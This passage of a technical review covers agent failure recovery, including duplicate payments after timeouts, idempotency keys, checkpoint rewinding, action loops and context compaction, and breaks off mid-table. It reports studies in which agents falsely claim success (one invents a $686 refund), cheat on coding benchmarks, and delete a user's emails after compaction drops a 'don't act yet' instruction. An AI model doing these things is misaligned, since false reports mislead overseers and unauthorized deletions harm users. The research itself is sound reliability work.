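These experiments used read-only and simulated tools, so a repeated call did no harm, but a repeated payment would. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a €900 invoice and receives a timeout, which means only that no reply arrived within the allowed period. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may have paid but its reply got lost, or the bank may still be processing the request and will pay in a minute. The agent's log contains the same timeout in all three cases.

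An agent can reduce the risk of paying twice by looking for the payment before it tries again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works with nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked first. When the first request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes. The check found nothing, so the agents sent another request, and both took effect. When the network delivered a single request twice without any error message, the rate was 74%. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

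Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Li compares a world in which the bank never executes the request with one in which it does so after a delay $\delta$. To complete the task in the first world, the agent must send the request again at some point. If $\delta$ is long enough, the agent has seen the same things in the second world by then, so it retries there too and the bank pays twice.

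Waiting before the check works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one execution in 99% of episodes. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84%. Agents that waited on their own initiative often chose the wrong period. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for a search index or similar list to update, but an agent can't tell from that update time how long the request itself might take.

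The strongest models created fewer duplicates when they had no way to check (13%) than when they could check (28% to 31%). Without a check, they queried a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened, in 87% of episodes.

When the harness, which is ordinary software, re-sent timed-out requests up to three times without telling the model, the share of episodes with the right number of executions fell from 72% to 50%.

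### Recording an intention before acting

An agent can tell after a timeout that it sent a request, but after a crash it may not be able to. This is because, as Eisenach and colleagues point out, an action and the record of its result are separate operations. If the harness writes to the log only after the bank replies, a crash between the payment and the log write leaves the payment with no entry.

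Databases handle this problem with write-ahead logging, in which they record a change in a log before making it. *LogAct* (2026) notes that databases can do this because their changes have a fixed structure and a defined way to undo or redo them. An agent's actions can be almost anything, and often have no defined way to undo them. A harness can still log each action before the agent takes it, and use the log to find out what it needs to check.

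In the invoice example, the harness first writes "intend to pay invoice 481, €900" and makes sure that the entry is safely on disk. It then sends the request. When the bank confirms the payment, the harness adds "paid" and the bank's reference number. After a crash, it will find the log in one of three states:

| In the log | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | No request went out | Pay the invoice |
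| Intention and outcome | The bank confirmed the payment | Don't pay again |
| Intention only | The bank may or may not have paid | Ask the bank |

The conclusion in the top row is safe only because the harness never sends a request before writing the intention.

If the log records the intention to make a payment but no outcome, the harness can check with the bank. If the bank has a record of the payment, the harness adds the missing outcome to the log. If the bank confirms that the request failed and cannot take effect later, the harness can send it again. If the bank confirms neither, the harness should leave the entry open or ask the user. An empty list of payments is inconclusive, because the payment may still be in progress.

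*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this kind of log by crashing an agent's software at chosen points. The agent's actions came from 96 stored model responses and targeted a small database, and a separate record tracked what actually happened to it. The full system logged intended actions and their outcomes, checked the database after a crash, and could reject duplicates. It repeated no actions in 200 trials, while three simpler systems each repeated 117.

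Removing one part at a time showed what each contributed. In all 170 relevant trials without the log of intentions and outcomes, the target had changed but the harness had no final record of it. With the log but no check after a crash, the system still created no duplicates, though it couldn't determine what had happened in any of 100 trials. Preventing a second payment is therefore easier than finding out whether the first one went through.

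The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because the trials left out model calls, which take up much of a real run. A more serious drawback is that the system did not mark an action as finished without complete evidence. When Xu made writes of that evidence fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved.

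### Idempotence keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a support ticket to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment to it is not. An idempotency key can make a payment idempotent. The sender attaches a unique identifier to the request, and the bank stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result instead of paying again.

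Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare the possible responses to a timeout when a check has found nothing. Applied to the invoice, their comparison gives these numbers of payments:

| Response | Request failed for good | Payment still in progress | Payment made but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

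Retrying with the same key is the only option that produces exactly one payment in every case. Liu and colleagues therefore count a retry as justified only if such a key protects it, or if there is proof that the original request failed and cannot take effect later. A retry that meets neither condition is unjustified even if it works.

When Li changed the simulated services so that all of them accepted keys, agents attached a key in 98% of episodes with a fault. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries with the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

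The service also has to check the keys. In one set of 960 trials in *UndoBench* (2026), all 436 duplicates came from services that didn't look for repeated requests.

Ordinary software stores a request and resends an exact copy, but an agent's language model usually writes the request again. Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the original request may then no longer match. If software computes the key from the text, "invoice 481" and "invoice no. 481" get different keys. If the model generates the key, it may generate a different one on the retry.

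Small details in the context can affect that choice. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also contained an "alternative key string". When the prompt called the same useless string a "candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40. Two related models, Sol and Terra, always reused the valid key.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied failures that occurred without planted faults. Their agents wrote blocks of code that changed several things in a row, such as a shopping cart and then an order. When a line failed, the earlier lines had already taken effect. In 70.6% of 1,897 such failures, the agent rewrote the code and repeated the earlier changes.

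The researchers estimate from a sample of 200 that 24.6% of recoveries did harm, with a wide margin of error (15.6% to 34.4%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which an idempotence key would not prevent.

In a 17-case pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, letting a model supply its own identifiers made no detectable difference. The model gave the same operation a new identifier even after the software reported a conflict. Keys computed from the content of each call would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but they would also have matched changes the task required in 30 cases. For example, an agent that empties a cart may need to add the same product again.

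It is better for the harness to create a key when it records an intention and reuse that key for every retry. Li recommends a version in which the harness replaces any new key the model supplies. The harness must still decide whether a rewritten request has the same intention as an earlier one. This isn't always clear from the wording, so it would probably help if the log also recorded the purpose of each action, such as which invoice a payment is meant to settle.

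### Checkpoints and rewinding

When an error damages the agent's own files and history, the harness may be able to return the agent to a checkpoint and let it try another way. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the model's context at that moment and a snapshot of the files in the working folder.

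An agent that believes it is stuck can call a tool that lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what the model wrote at each one, which tools it then used and which files changed. The agent chooses a checkpoint and must write a note about the failed attempt, including ideas that turned out to be false and other approaches to try. The system then restores the files and the context to that checkpoint and adds this note, along with any from earlier rewinds. It copies the steps before the checkpoint from the log instead of running them again.

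One test task shows why rewinding can be useful. An agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and generate a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there recreated damaged files, but they weren't identical to the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. Restarting restored the original files but erased the agent's finished repairs, and all 26 restarted attempts failed. An agent that rewound to just before it ran the catalogue program kept its repairs, carried back a note about the setting and met all ten requirements.

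Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes. These are the success rates of GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Rewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind without notes | 51.2% |
| Rewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the agent's context but not its files did much worse than never rewinding, probably because the history then described an earlier state of the files and misled the agent. Rewinding without notes also did worse than never rewinding, presumably because the agent tried the same failed approach again.

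The system cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. A restored agent can also repeat these actions, because its context dates from before it took them. Wang and colleagues mention payments as an example. The agent's note might warn about a payment, but only if the agent included it. A safer design would keep the log of outside actions separate from the checkpoints, so that a rewind doesn't remove it, and show the relevant entries to the restored agent.

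### Continue, rewind or restart?

An agent whose attempt has failed, or the harness that runs it, has four main options:

| Option | What the model can read | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The full history | As they are now |
| Rewind with notes | The history up to the checkpoint, plus notes | As they were at the checkpoint |
| Restart with notes | The task and the notes | As they were at the start |
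| Restart clean | Only the task | As they were at the start |

Zhuang and colleagues compared the first three. They built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 tasks, from existing engineering problems and gave each task 5 to 12 requirements. After each failed submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it hadn't met, and the run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. They also used Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks.

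| Tasks and model | Continue | Restart with notes | Rewind with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

Rewinding did best in every row, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarting was not statistically significant. MettleBench may favour rewinding, because many of its tasks involve operations that an agent cannot easily undo. The agent also wrote its own notes for a rewind, whereas for a restart a program assembled them from the test feedback. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of returning to the middle of a run.

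In a more direct test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and gave the agent another chance from exactly the same point. It completed 8% of the tasks when it could only continue and 30% when it could rewind. In all these tests, the agent also received feedback when its work was wrong, which often doesn't happen in ordinary use.

Continuing makes sense when the error is visible and the damage is small, as with the desktop errors that agents repaired quickly in ReInBench. It is also the safest choice after important outside actions, because the agent keeps the full record of them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, continuing did better than restarting, perhaps because a restart throws away finished work.

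Rewinding helps most when an agent has done a lot of good work before making an error that is hard to undo. But errors often begin early, as they did in the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues found that the error typically began 18% of the way through a failed run. Returning to just before such an error saves only about a fifth of the run, so rewinding would have little advantage over restarting.

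A checkpoint also doesn't help if the agent then follows the same faulty plan. Wang and colleagues judged from the logs, without rerunning the agents, that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56 others, they judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, which the restored agent would have followed again. A good note might have saved some of these 56 runs by warning the agent about the plan, but only if the agent had recognised what was wrong with it.

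Restarting with notes, as in the 2023 method Reflexion, suits errors that began early or that the agent cannot locate. The task should require few resources to repeat and have few side effects. However, if a note contains a wrong diagnosis, the agent may start each new attempt with the same false belief.

A clean restart avoids that risk, and it suits short tasks such as the programs in Jha's experiment. But the agent may well make the same mistake again. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment with very small models in which those that retried from a clean context repeated the failed call most often. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test clean restarts, but the drop from 87.8% to 51.2% when they removed the notes from rewinding suggests that an agent does much worse without a record of why it failed.

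## Does seeing its past actions stop an agent from repeating them?

Agents that rewound with notes on a failed attempt did much better than agents that rewound without them, so such notes can help an agent avoid repeating a failure. Search programs give a stronger reason to expect this, because a program that checks every move against a record of earlier moves can rule out endless loops. But a language model doesn't make this check automatically. It receives the record as text, and because it was trained to continue text, it may treat its past actions as a pattern to follow.

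### How search programs avoid going in circles

Suppose a program has to find a route across a large square grid, moving one square at a time. There are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten moves, but they all stay within the same 221 squares. A program that stores every square it has reached, and drops any route that arrives at a stored square, explores each square only once. If the grid is finite, the search must end because the program runs out of new squares.

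Tabu search, which Fred Glover introduced in 1986, stores much less. It suits problems such as timetabling, where a program starts with a complete solution and improves it by small changes. Suppose timetables A, B, C, D and E form a row in which each differs from the next by one change, and they contain 5, 2, 3, 4 and 1 clashes. A program that starts at B and always moves to the better neighbour will alternate between B and C forever. If it can't return to the timetable it has just left, it has to go from C to D and then to E, the best of the five.

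The ban usually covers only the last few moves, so a short list still permits longer loops. Many versions also allow a banned move if it would lead to a better solution than any found so far.

### When is an action the same as before?

Both methods need a way to tell that two states or moves are the same. Grid squares have coordinates, but an agent's actions are mostly text. Suppose an agent searches a file for "login", then "log-in", then "sign in". A harness that compares only the wording would find no repetition, though the agent may be repeating the mistake of assuming that the fault is in that file.

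An agent is sometimes right to repeat a command. After a coding agent edits a program, it should rerun the same tests because the code has changed. A ban on repeated commands would stop it from testing its repair, so the harness has to compare each action together with the state in which the agent took it.

For this comparison, a designer has to choose the details of the state that matter, such as the contents of the project's files. The complete state never recurs exactly, because the agent's context grows at every step and even a clock on the screen makes each observation new. The harness misses loops if it compares too many details, because every state looks new, but if it compares too few, different situations look the same and it may block an action that would now work.

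### Loops in practice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured repetition in the 24 Loud/Quiet tasks, which involve simulated services such as travel booking and messaging. Six models attempted the tasks, and the software introduced one fault in most runs. The table shows how often an agent then called the same tool at least three times in a row, and how often those calls were identical.

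| Fault | Same tool | Same tool and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Tool no longer available | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| Renamed parameter | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Plausible but wrong result | 22.2% | 0.8% |

The figure of 22.2% is therefore not a rate of exact loops. Some of these runs probably contained no loop, since a task might require an agent to send three messages in a row. Kraishan gives no rate for runs without faults, so the figures don't show how much of the repetition the faults caused. The figures also leave out loops in which an agent alternates between tools or between pages, as the shopping agent in ReInBench did.

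Loops can do more damage in longer runs. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending business. Its decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Wang and colleagues note that every model tested had runs that derailed through misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders or repeated loops. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who introduced the benchmark in 2025, found no clear correlation between these failures and when the context filled up. Losing old entries is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

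Pokémon games have produced similar cases. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent days in a single cave while playing Pokémon Red on a public stream. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes an agent playing Pokémon Blue that tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. The model could accept more than a million tokens, so a lack of space doesn't explain the problem. Google called the observation anecdotal, but it suggests that a longer visible history doesn't always reduce repetition.

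Newer models do better at such games. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in far fewer steps than OpenAI's earlier o3. METR's tests also now cover longer tasks, which suggests that leading agents either enter fewer loops or escape from more of them. But neither result is a count of loops. Kraishan's six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, so the rates in the table may be too high for the strongest models of late 2026.

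### How errors can breed errors

Seeing its past actions might encourage an agent to repeat them, because language models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues. In a text full of arithmetic mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation. A model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors is called self-conditioning.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested for this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words an integer from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

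All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was completing fewer than half of its runs without a mistake by turn 15. To fall that far in 15 turns, a model needs an average error rate of about

$$1 - 0.5^{1/15} \approx 4.5\%$$

per turn. The error rate also rose as the runs continued.

This rise could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gave the last total as 57 and the next word was worth 20, 77 was correct.

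Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect called self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors.

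A simple calculation shows how this feedback can build up. Suppose a model's error rate is $a$ when its history is clean, and rises by $b$ times the share of errors in the history. In a long run, the share of errors $f$ settles where

$$f = a + bf, \quad\text{so}\quad f = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

If $a$ is 2%, the model eventually makes errors in 4% of its turns when $b$ is 0.5, and in 20% when $b$ is 0.9. These values are illustrative, but they show that a model with a low initial error rate can become unreliable if it is sensitive enough to its own errors.

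### Do reasoning models escape?

When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, the models stopped self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains reasoning models by rewarding successful results, may make them less likely to continue a pattern. They also suggest that the models may have treated each turn more independently because the harness removed earlier reasoning from the history.

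Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models continued to self-condition when the history contained reasoning with errors. Instructions to check the previous total before continuing helped Gemma 3 models in early turns, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from the checks and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing them.

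The evidence that reasoning models avoid self-conditioning comes from one family of models and one task. Sinha and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and other leading reasoning models, but only on how many numbers they could add in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 432. These results measure how reliably the models follow a long procedure, not how they respond to their own past errors. It is reasonable to expect less self-conditioning from today's leading models, since they also reason before they act, but the single-turn test doesn't establish it.

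Keeping a running total also differs from an agent's work. As Pakhomov and colleagues point out, the experiment had no environment, so the errors existed only in the text. To look for the pattern in real agents, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three benchmarks, searching for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. Such loops therefore seem common in failed runs, but the sight of earlier errors may not have caused them, because an agent with a false belief would also repeat itself.

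### A failed call in the log

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, comes closer to an agent's situation by testing the effect of a failed tool call and its error message. The six models were very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. They worked with simulated office tools such as a calendar and a contact list. Gumaan took a correct call, introduced a typical mistake such as a missing argument, and measured how likely each model was to write the faulty call in different contexts:

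| Context | Is the faulty call visible? | Information about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | No | None |
| Standard log | Yes | The error message |
| Neutral log | Yes | A note that the system recorded the call |
| Description | No | The tool's name and the kind of error |

For each case, Gumaan compared the faulty call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. The faulty call's share of the four calls' combined probability averaged 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 with the standard log. With that log, the share for individual models ranged from 0.25 to 0.88. These shares cover only four candidate calls, so the 0.54 doesn't mean that models would repeat 54% of their failures. If the models always chose the most likely next token, they would reproduce the faulty call exactly in 19% of cases with the standard log and in none before the attempt.

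The neutral log makes it possible to separate the effect of the call's text from the effect of the error message. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability of writing the faulty call, then

$$\ell_{\text{standard}} - \ell_{\text{before}} = (\ell_{\text{neutral}} - \ell_{\text{before}}) + (\ell_{\text{standard}} - \ell_{\text{neutral}}).$$

The total increase averaged 17.4 units, of which 14.5 (83%) came from having the call's text in the context. The error message added slightly to the increase, perhaps because it often repeats the tool name and argument. In a second test, where the models repaired short programs, the error message slightly reduced the probability of repeating the faulty program, but this reduction was tiny compared with the effect of having the program's text in the context.

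Replacing the text of the failed call with a description cut the increase in the call's log-probability by 76%, from 17.4 to about 4.1 units. Exact repeats almost disappeared. A note stating only that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the text of the call. Neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. When the same call failed a second time, its log-probability rose by another 3.3 units, so repeated failures can make further repeats more likely.

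The correct call also became more likely after a failure, because it usually shares most of its text with the faulty one. But the likelihood of the faulty call increased much more, shifting the gap between them by 13.1 units toward the faulty call.

### Why a clean context caused the most repeats

Gumaan then ran one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks with up to six actions each. The model always wrote the most likely next token. The second column gives the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure, and the third gives the share of runs that used all six actions and included a repeat.

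| What the harness did after a failure | Exact repeats | Ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Kept both, but blocked the failed call's text | 8% | 12% | 42% |

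The clean context made the faulty call least likely when Gumaan measured probabilities, but it led to the most repeats when the model chose its own actions. The results differ because of who chose the faulty call. In the probability test, Gumaan supplied it, and the model was usually unlikely to write it unprompted. In the 24 tasks, the model had chosen the call because it was the most likely one in that context. Deleting the failure restored the same context, so the model made the same choice again.

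The repeat rate of 80% is close to the maximum, because in a run of six identical failures, only five (83%) can be repeats. A model that sampled its output with some randomness would do better after a clean restart, because it would repeat the failed call only as often as it would normally make that call.

Reducing repetition did not help the model solve more tasks. About 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the task needed a tool call, and no change to the log could fix that. The instruction not to repeat actions raised success from 10 tasks to 14, but the drop in exact repeats was too small to rule out chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the improvement.

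These results may not apply to much larger models. Within each family that Gumaan tested, the larger model showed a smaller effect. Most of the larger models in the first study by Woo and colleagues had the opposite problem and retried too rarely.

### Should failed attempts stay in view?

Developers disagree about what to do with failed attempts. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) draws on work on Manus, a general-purpose agent. According to Woo and colleagues' summary, Ji argues that failed actions should stay in the context because a model that sees the evidence will stop repeating them. Ji also favours a context that only grows, since the provider can then reuse its earlier computation. *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (Schmid, 2025) reports that Manus's harness has since changed, partly to deal with "context rot", a decline in performance as the context grows.

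A full context is itself a reason to clear old attempts. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that the model may forget earlier instructions or make more mistakes as its context fills. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, adds a mathematical argument. Suppose an agent's first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$, and each later attempt succeeds with a lower probability $p_1$ because the earlier failures are still in its context. Its chance of success within $K$ attempts is

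$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

If clearing the context restores the original probability, the chance of succeeding within $K$ attempts rises to $1 - (1-p_0)^K$. Yang applied the formula to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of programming problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts at the original success rate would have solved 98.6%. Yang's formula matches the actual result if $p_1$, the success rate on each retry, is 11.3%.

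The match is weak evidence, because Yang chose the one unknown value to fit the one remaining figure. Differences in difficulty between problems could also explain the result. If an agent always solves three-quarters of the problems and can never solve the rest, more attempts add nothing, even with a clean context. Yang's figures for two other agents support this explanation. Both started every attempt afresh, yet USEagent solved 49.5% of its problems within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected from independent attempts, and OpenHands solved 44.1%, compared with 79.0%.

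Yang concludes that clearing the context always helps, but this assumes that a clean attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Gumaan's small model shows how this assumption can fail, because a model without randomness will make the same choice again.

A description of the failure is often a good compromise because it tells the agent what to avoid without giving it the exact text to copy. This fits AgentRewind's results, where removing the failed steps helped only when the agent also received notes about them. But a description can omit a detail the agent needs to find its mistake, such as a wrong digit in an account number. The harness can reduce this risk by keeping the full call in its log and letting the agent look it up.

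Sinha and colleagues tested a simpler way to limit exposure to past errors by showing the model only its most recent turns. Shorter histories improved performance on the running total, because the model needed only the last total to continue. This method suits few agent tasks. An agent looking for a bug, for example, would lose its record of the places it had already checked.

The best choice probably depends on the model. Gumaan's results favour a description for a small model that doesn't reason before acting. Ji's advice is more plausible for a strong reasoning model, because such a model gets more evidence from the full record and may be less inclined to copy what it sees. Comparing the two approaches on current models, with the same tasks and feedback, would help settle the dispute.

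### Detecting a stall

A harness can also check for loops without relying on the model to notice them. The crudest rule stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. This limits how long a loop can last but can't distinguish a loop from slow progress. Kraishan stopped runs after 15 tool calls, and 23.2% of the runs without faults reached that limit, compared with 24.8% to 31.7% of the runs with faults.

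A repeat counter stops or warns the agent after several similar actions. How often it acts depends heavily on what counts as similar. In Kraishan's data, a rule triggered by three identical calls would have acted in at most 1.8% of the runs with any given fault, and would have missed reworded attempts. A rule triggered by three calls to the same tool would have acted in up to 22.2%, including runs where the agent was doing useful work.

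Ordinary software should do the counting, or at least write the count into the context. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter stayed accurate in its tests. In a related experiment by Pai and Xian, the model had to track the round number without writing it down and lost count.

The right limit depends on how often a retry works. Suppose a tool has failed, the fault is temporary with probability $s$, and each retry of a temporary fault succeeds with probability $q$. After $k$ failed retries, the probability that the fault is temporary is

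$$\frac{s(1-q)^k}{s(1-q)^k + 1 - s}.$$

If $s$ is 80% and $q$ is 50%, the first retry has a 40% chance of success. The chance for the next retry falls to 17% after three failures and about 6% after five. A limit of three to five retries would be reasonable here if each one uses few resources and does no harm. The count should restart when something relevant changes, so that a coding agent can rerun its tests after every edit.

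A progress rule counts the steps since the agent last got closer to its goal. Progress might mean passing another test for a coding agent, or finding a new fact for a research agent. This rule can catch loops that a repeat counter misses, including the switching between two product pages in ReInBench. However, it needs a good measure of progress, and an agent may do useful work for a long time before that measure changes.

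### Forcing a change of approach

Once a rule has detected a loop, the harness can force the agent to do something else. Gumaan's block on failed calls, which works much like a tabu list, prevents the model from completing the exact text of any call that has already failed. This reduced the share of runs that ended in a loop from 29% to 12%, but did not increase the number of tasks the model solved.

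One run shows why such a ban may achieve little. Without the ban, the model made the same call five times, trying to write a file with an invalid argument. With the ban, it kept the invalid argument but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the harness recorded no exact repeats even though the original mistake remained. A permanent ban also prevents a sensible retry after a temporary fault, so it should expire or depend on the state, as bans in tabu search do.

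Kraishan's results also suggest that changing the action is not enough for recovery. After a fault, the reasoning versions of the models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than the ordinary versions did, but they recovered no more often. Likewise, when Magentic-One's lead agent made new plans to escape a loop, it kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

A forced change is more likely to help if it makes the agent reconsider its approach. The harness could show the agent its goal and a short description of the failed attempts, then ask it to identify the assumption they share and make a plan that doesn't depend on it. In the file search, the agent would have to question whether the fault is in that file, instead of choosing another search term. This design is plausible, but there is little evidence on how well such interventions work. Google's Agent Development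 Kit, for example, can retry a failed tool up to three times with guidance to reflect on the error. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues looked for controlled evaluations of this feature and similar ones in other frameworks and found none.

Forced changes also carry a risk. Gumaan points out that if actions have side effects, an agent that keeps trying new ones may do more damage than one that stays stuck. An agent that fails to delete a file might next try changing the file's permissions, then deleting the whole folder. When the possible actions become riskier or less related to the user's request, the harness should stop the agent and have it report what it has tried.

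## What happens when the log does not match the world?

An agent needs an accurate log to report what it has tried and to plan its next step. Some entries are wrong from the start, as when a command fails without printing an error and the agent assumes it worked. Others are right at first but become outdated. A colleague may edit a file after the agent has read it, or a harness may rewind the agent to a checkpoint from before it sent an email, which stays sent. A summary that replaces the log may also omit or change something.

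A log entry can match the world and still mislead. Pakhomov and colleagues found many such cases in AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents fill in a plan, such as a week's meals. Agents declared the task finished in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those runs (37%), the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's receipt had correctly confirmed as stored. Receipts were more dependable in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, where all 72 successful database changes that the researchers examined had taken effect.

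### False reports of success

Agents also report actions they never took. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database had no record of either. Advani calls this a false success and counts such cases among 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight model families. They made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks.

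In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check whether an action had worked. This may explain the low rate, but the tasks differed in other ways too. Most runs in the study succeeded, so false successes made up only about 6% of all runs. Among failed runs, the share falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for the best model family to 79% for the worst, which was a reasoning model. On AppWorld, older models such as GPT-4o reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs that Advani counted.

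### What compaction removes

Compaction usually begins when the history fills 90% to 95% of the context. The harness prompts the model to summarise its work, then starts a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, information that the summary omits does not reach the model in later steps. The model then writes the next summary from a history that already lacks it. Exact numbers and exceptions to rules are especially likely to disappear, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026).

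*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents' summaries left out during long coding tasks. In one benchmark, an agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, basing its code on it or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness had asked the model to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Part of the increase may come from differences in how often the models compacted, because the GPT models probably wrote most of the later summaries.

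These losses barely affected the scores of the two models with the largest contexts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their work in files, whereas the rules existed only in the context. Saving the full history to a file did not improve scores. Agents cheated in some runs, but they began before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries preserved 81% of them. They lost only 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

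Losing an instruction of the last kind can have serious effects. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions after compaction and a message such as "continue". It deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions whose summaries included the instruction (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

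Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions probably continued partly because a summary can change the task as well as omit a rule. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

In a larger test, summaries preserved only 17% of such instructions on average, compared with 81% in real coding sessions. The rate was probably lower because the researchers inserted the instructions into long, often unrelated conversations and mostly used smaller models to summarise them. A separate list of the user's constraints, which the harness added to each summary, preserved over 90%.

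### Correcting the log but not the world

A harness that compacts or repairs a history can also hide errors that remain in the world. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this in two experiments. The first used 319 saved states from AgentCE-Bench in which an agent had stored a wrong value in its plan. The researchers edited the log but not the plan, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries that the model got right.

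| Log given to the model | Recovery |
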